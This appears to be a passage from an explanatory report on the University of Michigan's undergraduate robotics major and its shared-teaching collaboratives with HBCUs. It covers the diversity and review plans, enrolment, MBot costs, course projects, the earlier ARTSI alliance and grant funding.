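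The university should be able to produce better data on who studies robotics. The University of Michigan Office of the Registrar's *Current Reports* include enrolment by major and enrolment by race, and universities report the sex and race of graduates in each field to IPEDS, the federal education database. IPEDS does not record family income, which the department would have to get from financial aid records. UConn has published figures for its own small robotics program, which had 59 majors in autumn 2024, of whom seven were women and 20 belonged to US minorities.

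### The promised checks

In place of accreditation, the proposal called for a review every six years, first by a faculty committee and then by outside experts, at least one of them from a new Diversity Advisory Board. The board would meet every year and advise on whether the curriculum was fair, inclusive and technically sound. Several people had already agreed to join.

By 2026 the department had a Robotics Advisory Board, but its description doesn't identify it as the board from the proposal. Michigan Robotics' *Advisory Board* lists 13 members, nearly all from industry, who advise the department's chair on vision and strategy. The description doesn't mention diversity. The department may have broadened its original plan or dropped it and started again.

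The yearly surveys were the most promising idea. They would cover everyone who had ever enrolled in a robotics course, including people who then chose another subject. Students who left could explain better than those who stayed whether weak preparation, isolation or a paid job had made them leave. Jenkins and his co-authors named the annual diversity reports of Michigan's Computer Science and Engineering division as a model for reporting the results. The division was still publishing them in 2024, when its *CSE Climate and DEI Report 2023 2024* described itself as a public record of statistics and activities. The robotics department's public information on the major includes no comparable report or survey results. If the six years run from the launch, the first full review is due in 2028.

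### Concentrations, transfer students and a new associate chair

Newman reports in *Five new concentrations for undergraduate robotics major* that students and employers asked for clearer ways to show specialisation. Since autumn 2026, majors have been able to choose a concentration in perception and reasoning, dynamics and control, hardware and sensors, human-robot interaction, or "full stack" robotics. Concentrations are optional and use at least 12 of the credits already required for the degree.

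The options answer part of the complaint that a broad degree sacrifices depth. A line on a transcript may help most for graduates who have no contacts to vouch for them. But the full-stack option requires six core courses, including a new one on robot control, plus two others. At the recommended limit of two core courses a term, those six take at least three terms, so a student who discovers robotics late will find the option harder to fit in.

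Direct transfer entry could do more for equity. Since the winter 2026 admissions cycle, students at other institutions have been able to apply directly to the robotics major. Michigan requires only 50 of the degree's 128 credits to come from the Ann Arbor campus, so a student could start at a cheaper community college. Several community colleges have two-year robotics programs. How much this helps will depend on which credits the university accepts and how many transfer students it admits.

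Leia Stirling, one of the proposal's co-authors, had succeeded Jenkins as associate chair for undergraduate studies by March 2026.

### Michigan's law and the end of the diversity plan

Michigan's constitution barred the designers from building the degree around racial preferences. In 2006, voters approved Proposal 2, which became Article I, section 26 and forbids public universities to give preferential treatment on the basis of race, sex, colour, ethnicity or national origin. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action* (2014). The major's equity measures apply to every student, and the stated concern with high schools is race-neutral.

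The University of Michigan has struggled to maintain racial diversity through race-neutral measures. In a 2022 brief to the Supreme Court, it said that the Black share of undergraduates had fallen from about 7% in 2006 to about 4% in 2021, despite years of outreach.

The university had also run a large diversity program since 2016. The engineering college took part in the second phase, and its *College of Engineering DEI 2.0* (2024) includes goals for recruiting and keeping a diverse community. In October 2024, Nicholas Confessore argued in *The New York Times Magazine* that the university had spent about a quarter of a billion dollars on the effort with disappointing results. On 27 March 2025, university leaders announced that they were closing the central Office of Diversity, Equity and Inclusion and the Office for Health Equity and Inclusion, and ending the university-wide plan. They cited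 federal orders and guidance. They also defended the record, noting that the number of first-generation undergraduates had risen by 46% and the number receiving Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students, by more than 32%. They partly credited scholarships and outreach to schools, which suggests some of the gains could outlast the offices.

The announcement did not set out any changes to the robotics major, but the department now describes the degree differently. Ingram's launch article emphasised equity and inclusion, while *Why robotics?* recommends the major for its breadth, rigour and value to employers, and does not mention equity. New leadership or a different audience could explain the difference as easily as politics could.

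## The Distributed Teaching Collaboratives

The robotics major can only help students who get into Michigan. Through the Distributed Teaching Collaboratives, Jenkins is trying to reach students at other colleges, where he thinks the main obstacle is professors' lack of time. In Jenkins and Cunningham, he says he teaches one class a term, while colleagues at HBCUs and other teaching-focused colleges teach three or four, sometimes five. Each class also needs a website, videos, grading software, a forum for questions and accommodations for disabled students. A professor teaching four classes has little time to write a new course, and a robotics course also needs working robots.

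Jenkins wants professors to share this work. He compares the idea to "a GitHub for college classes", referring to the website where programmers publish code for others to copy and adapt. ROB 102, the first-year programming course, already works this way. The University of Michigan's *ROB 102* page on GitHub shows that the autumn 2024 course began as a copy of the 2023 version, which began as a copy of the 2022 version.

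### How a shared course runs

A collaborative begins with professors at two or more institutions who want to teach the same subject. For ROB 101, these were Jessy Grizzle and Dwayne Joseph, who teaches mathematics at Morehouse College, an HBCU in Atlanta. Before the pandemic, they had already planned to combine classroom and remote teaching. In autumn 2020 they taught the first class together over Zoom, using Grizzle's new textbook, and students from the different colleges talked in online chat groups.

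The professors put their course materials online so that anyone can build a class from them. Each partner offers the course to its own students. In ROB 102's "flipped" format, students watch recorded lectures in their own time, then spend class time programming robots at their own college. Some homework is the same at every college. Todd Shurn, an associate professor at Howard University, an HBCU in Washington, D.C., explains in a Michigan Engineering video that students there work in pairs and get online help from Michigan's teaching assistants.

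A partner can eventually run a course without Michigan, as Morehouse now does with linear algebra. Morehouse students worked as teaching assistants when Howard first offered ROB 101, and Jenkins wants more undergraduates to do this.

Michigan first shared ROB 102 in autumn 2021, with Berea College in Kentucky, a partner that is not an HBCU. According to the University of Michigan's *Archive* of that first course, Jenkins and Jana Pavlasek, then a doctoral student, taught it with Jasmine Jones and Jan Pearce of Berea. All four teaching assistants came from Michigan. Most of the materials were open, but Michigan kept the recordings of two sessions, on machine learning and the Julia language, for its own students.

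### From a fixed distance to a maze

ROB 102 students start by making a robot keep a fixed distance from an object. A student holds a panel in front of the robot, which follows when the student pulls the panel away and backs up when the student pushes it forward. Jenkins calls this the "Aha! moment" of the course.

Pavlasek, Riopelle and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a versatile robot framework for undergraduate robotics education*, describe the short program as a loop that reads the latest laser scan, compares the distance ahead with a target and sends a command to the motors. With a target of 0.5 metres, the robot drives forward if the panel is 0.8 metres away and reverses if it is 0.3 metres away. A robot that always moves at the same speed will overshoot and jerk back and forth around the target. Students fix this by making the speed depend on the error, which is the difference between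 the actual and target distances. If the speed in metres per second is half the error in metres, an error of 0.3 metres gives a speed of 0.15 and an error of 0.02 gives 0.01, so the robot slows down as it nears the target.

The first full project, following a wall, builds on this exercise. The laser measures distances in all directions, and its shortest reading gives the direction of the nearest part of the wall. The wall runs at right angles to that direction, so the program rotates the direction 90 degrees and drives the robot that way. The loop from the first exercise keeps the robot from drifting closer or further away.

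Next the robot has to reach a goal with obstacles in the way. In "bug navigation", it heads towards the goal until it meets an obstacle, follows its edge as if it were a wall, and heads for the goal again when it can. This needs no map, but the robot may take a long way round. For the third project, students give the robot a map divided into squares. The program marks every open square one step from the robot, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Tracing the steps back gives a route with the fewest steps, which the robot follows through a maze.

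The last project introduces machine learning by having students train a program to recognise images. Some Michigan students have stuck handwritten digits on the walls of a maze for the robot to use as signposts.

Beginners can do all this in one term because they don't have to write all the code. Sensing, mapping and motor control run as separate programs on the robot, and coordinating them normally takes advanced programming skills. Pavlasek and colleagues built a tool that lets a student's program read a sensor or move the robot with a simple command. The tool adds a slight delay, which matters little at the speeds the course needs.

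### The MBot and the cost of a class

The MBot is a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Michigan Engineering puts the price of the ROB 102 kit at $360, and Michigan supplies the kits to partners that are minority-serving institutions. A class of 24 students working in pairs needs 12 kits, which cost $4,320 in total.

*MBot* (Gaskell, Pavlasek and colleagues, 2023) gives a total cost of $385 for the version used in ROB 102, although the prices in its parts list add up to $365. It also lists alternatives, including the TurtleBot 4 Lite, which has the same kinds of sensor but cost $1,200, or $14,400 for 12. The JetBot cost $260 but had no laser scanner, which students need for following walls. Michigan also designed a basic MBot for about $100, but it has neither a scanner nor a camera.

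The robots also take up professors' time, which the partners lack. Pavlasek and colleagues acknowledge that setting up a fleet is still a burden on staff, and that instructors need training to use and fix the robots. This offsets some of the time professors save by sharing lectures.

*Intro to Programming in the Age of AI* (Du, 2026) describes the Michigan course that Du and Jenkins taught. In autumn 2024 it had 35 students and nine undergraduate assistants, some of them part-time, who taught, charged batteries and replaced broken motors. Even with this help, one student complained of spending "an excessive amount of time" on a faulty robot. A professor teaching four courses at a small college may have no such help.

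Michigan held a summer session from 26 to 30 June 2023, partly funded by Amazon, to prepare its partners. Faculty and student instructors came from Berea, Howard, Morehouse and Kennesaw State University in Georgia, according to Ahearn's *Robotics Distributed Teaching Collaborative Summer Session* (2023). They worked through the ROB 102 projects in four days and learned to assemble the robots and install their software. The organisers expected them to arrive knowing C++, the course's main programming language. The group also agreed on common terms for robotics concepts and tasks so that students at every college would understand shared homework.

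### From 13 partner students to 185

Michigan Engineering has published enrolment figures for ROB 101, but not for partner students in ROB 102. The first class included one student from Spelman College, an HBCU for women in Atlanta. Howard and Florida A&M University, an HBCU in Tallahassee, joined later.

| | First class, autumn 2020 | Total by autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39 | nearly 1,000 |
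| Atlanta colleges | 13 (12 Morehouse, 1 Spelman) | 57 |
| Howard | – | 76 |
| Florida A&M | – | 52 |
| Partners' share | 25% | about 16% |

The partners' share fell because Michigan's own enrolment grew faster, which doesn't mean that Michigan neglected them. Their total rose from 13 to 185, but mostly because more universities joined. The Atlanta colleges contributed 44 students in the four years after the first class, or about 11 a year, slightly fewer than they started with. The total may leave out students in the classes Morehouse ran alone, so the course could have grown there more than the figures show. The figures also don't show how many students passed.

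By 2024, the effort had grown to four courses. Michigan taught Applied Optimal Control, which covers finding the best way to move a robot, with Florida A&M. It taught Deep Learning for Robotic Perception with the University of Minnesota and the Colorado School of Mines, which are not HBCUs, so sharing a specialised course can evidently appeal to well-resourced universities too.

### Starting with the classroom

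Jenkins says "the place to start is the classroom" for a university that wants a respectful relationship with HBCUs. Research partnerships can follow once professors have taught together and know what each other's students can do. In the abstract of his Indiana lecture, Jenkins (2024) presented shared teaching as a way to build equitable partnerships and help more students reach graduate study. Michigan gets potential graduate students who already know its methods, and its undergraduates meet a wider range of classmates.

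Shurn sees access as the main benefit. Faculty at smaller institutions concentrate on basic computer science, he says, so a class with a specialist gives students a chance to "go deep, or at least begin to go deep." Some might never otherwise have used this kind of robot. Perry Sweeper, a professor of practice at Morehouse, said at the summer session that there was a lot of interest in creating a robotics program there, and that bringing in these classes was a first step.

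A new program would make the courses more valuable to partner students. At Michigan, ROB 102 counts towards the engineering college's first-year requirements and leads into the robotics major. Faculty at partner institutions have taught it as a special topics course to computer science and engineering students, who may have no second robotics course to take.

Shurn and Sweeper both made their comments in material that Michigan produced to promote the program, which was unlikely to include serious complaints. Neither has published an independent account of the collaboration. A paper by partner faculty on what worked and what did not would be much better evidence.

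### Who decides what to teach

A rich university that supplies the lectures, robots and assistants may end up deciding what its partners teach. Jenkins calls the relationship an exchange, because the partners' professors teach so many classes that they quickly gain experience his Michigan colleagues lack. Pavlasek says in the video that partners' ideas keep improving Michigan's courses. Neither gives an example of a change a partner suggested.

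Partners have had some freedom to adapt ROB 102. Gaskell and colleagues' list of courses shows that Berea called its version an introduction to AI and autonomous systems and left out the introductory programming. Howard kept the programming but dropped image recognition. Both schools were still selecting material from a course that Michigan designed for a robot it had built.

At least one HBCU student, Priscilla Saarah, helped with the design before the course opened. She was a biology student at Dillard University in New Orleans and a remote summer intern on the team. In *First-Year Robotics Course Development for University of Michigan*, written with Jenkins and van Genderen, Saarah reports that she was one of the team's two least experienced programmers and so tried out the projects as a model student. This was useful because the experts had trouble remembering what first-year students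 know. But testing a course is different from deciding what should be in it. For the partnership to be equal, professors at HBCUs would need to design some of the courses from the beginning.

### Whether remote students get less

Grizzle argues that students at HBCUs are not getting "a second-class education" by taking ROB 101 remotely, because about 80% of Michigan's students also choose to attend that way. This is good evidence that the remote version is convenient, but Michigan students who watch from a dormitory can still see an instructor in person or come to the next class, which students in Atlanta can't do. Jenkins told Cunningham that a lot of learning happens in office hours, one-on-one or in a small group, and that online materials cannot replace a teacher.

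ROB 102 handles this better because the partner college has its own instructor in the classroom. The quality of the course then depends on how well that instructor knows the robots and how much time they have.

In 2022, Jenkins reported that contact with Michigan students had helped students at Morehouse and Berea see that they were doing just as well as their Michigan peers and struggling with the same things. He thought this gave them the confidence to succeed in graduate school. Neither he nor the partners have published grades or pass rates to support the comparison. They could check it easily, since students at different colleges do some of the same homework.

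The published evaluations of ROB 102 are inconclusive. Pavlasek and colleagues had not yet measured how well students learned with the MBot, and Du covers only Michigan. Students there rated the course 4.8 out of 5 on average, and most scored above 3 out of 4 on the quizzes. But only nine students in 2024 and three in 2025 reported little or no programming experience, although supporting such students is one of the course's main aims.

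### What ARTSI achieved earlier

Jenkins was working with HBCUs long before he moved to Michigan. In 2008 he led Brown's part in Advancing Robotics Technology for Societal Impact (ARTSI), an alliance of HBCUs and research universities. Andrew Williams of Spelman and David Touretzky of Carnegie Mellon led the alliance, and the National Science Foundation gave it $2 million over three years, according to The EDU Ledger's *Robotics Education Spreads Among HBCUs*. Jenkins told Brown University (2008) that the aim was to strengthen pathways from HBCUs to graduate study in computer science, which is still his aim.

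ARTSI began with eight HBCUs, grew to 17 and bought robots for all of them. It trained professors, helped them start courses and held a student research conference each year. It also sent students to research laboratories for eight to ten weeks in the summer. By the end of 2013, 102 students had done this, according to the alliance's final report, posted on Grantome, a database of research grants. An internship gives a student much closer contact with research than a class does, but ROB 101 reached 76 students at Howard alone. That reach supports Jenkins's decision to start with the classroom, though ARTSI had also done well there, with more than 350 students taking the 16 robotics courses that its members offered for the first time.

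ARTSI published results that Michigan has not. It trained 28 HBCU professors who had never studied robotics, and 43% of its graduating students went on to graduate school. Of the 58 summer interns who had graduated, 21 (36%) had earned or were studying for a graduate degree in computing. These figures have no comparison group, and students who join a robotics alliance are probably more interested in research than their classmates. ARTSI's report also mistakenly describes growth from 179 to 493 students as a 275% increase, when it was 175%.

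The evidence for Michigan's effort is limited to individual cases. Newman reports in *College robots, tweaked with Scratch, inspire younger students* that Kori Kobylak took ROB 102 at Berea and then spent a summer as an intern at Michigan, where the team adapted the MBot for children. Jenkins hopes to build this kind of route. To find out how common it is, Michigan and its partners would have to follow everyone who took the courses and count how many entered graduate school, at Michigan or elsewhere.

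### Grants and permanent staff

Toyota Research Institute supported the development of ROB 101 and ROB 102. In 2022, Amazon and the Sloan Foundation, a charity that funds science and education, paid to expand the program. Representatives of Toyota and Amazon said their companies wanted to hire a more diverse group of roboticists. Such support could disappear if hiring slows or the companies change their priorities.

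Jenkins said in 2024 that the courses could not keep running and growing without supporters. The program needed more instructors, and permanent staff to coordinate them. Open materials give partners some protection. Morehouse, for example, could go on teaching linear algebra if Michigan's money ran out. ROB 102 is more vulnerable because somebody has to repair the robots and update their software.

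The Sloan Foundation (2025) has since awarded Michigan $852,256 to launch a consortium for the collaboratives, with Jenkins in charge. The award would buy MBots for nearly 200 classes of 24, so the robots cost little compared with the people needed to run the program. Sloan money had already supported Brody Riopelle, an engineer who worked on the MBot and had been a teaching assistant in the first ROB 102, but a grant-funded post like his is not permanent.

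The university ended its diversity plan in March 2025, but the collaboratives have continued. The Michigan Robotics department's *Partnerships* web page still describes work with HBCUs and other minority-serving institutions.

In 2026 the Sloan Foundation awarded $199,894 to a partner, the Atlanta University Center Consortium, which includes Morehouse and Spelman, to support a training and dissemination hub for the linear algebra collaborative, now called LinearROB (Sloan Foundation, 2026). Joseph, who taught the first shared class with Grizzle, leads the project. If the hub trains enough instructors, other colleges could learn to teach the course through Atlanta instead of Michigan.
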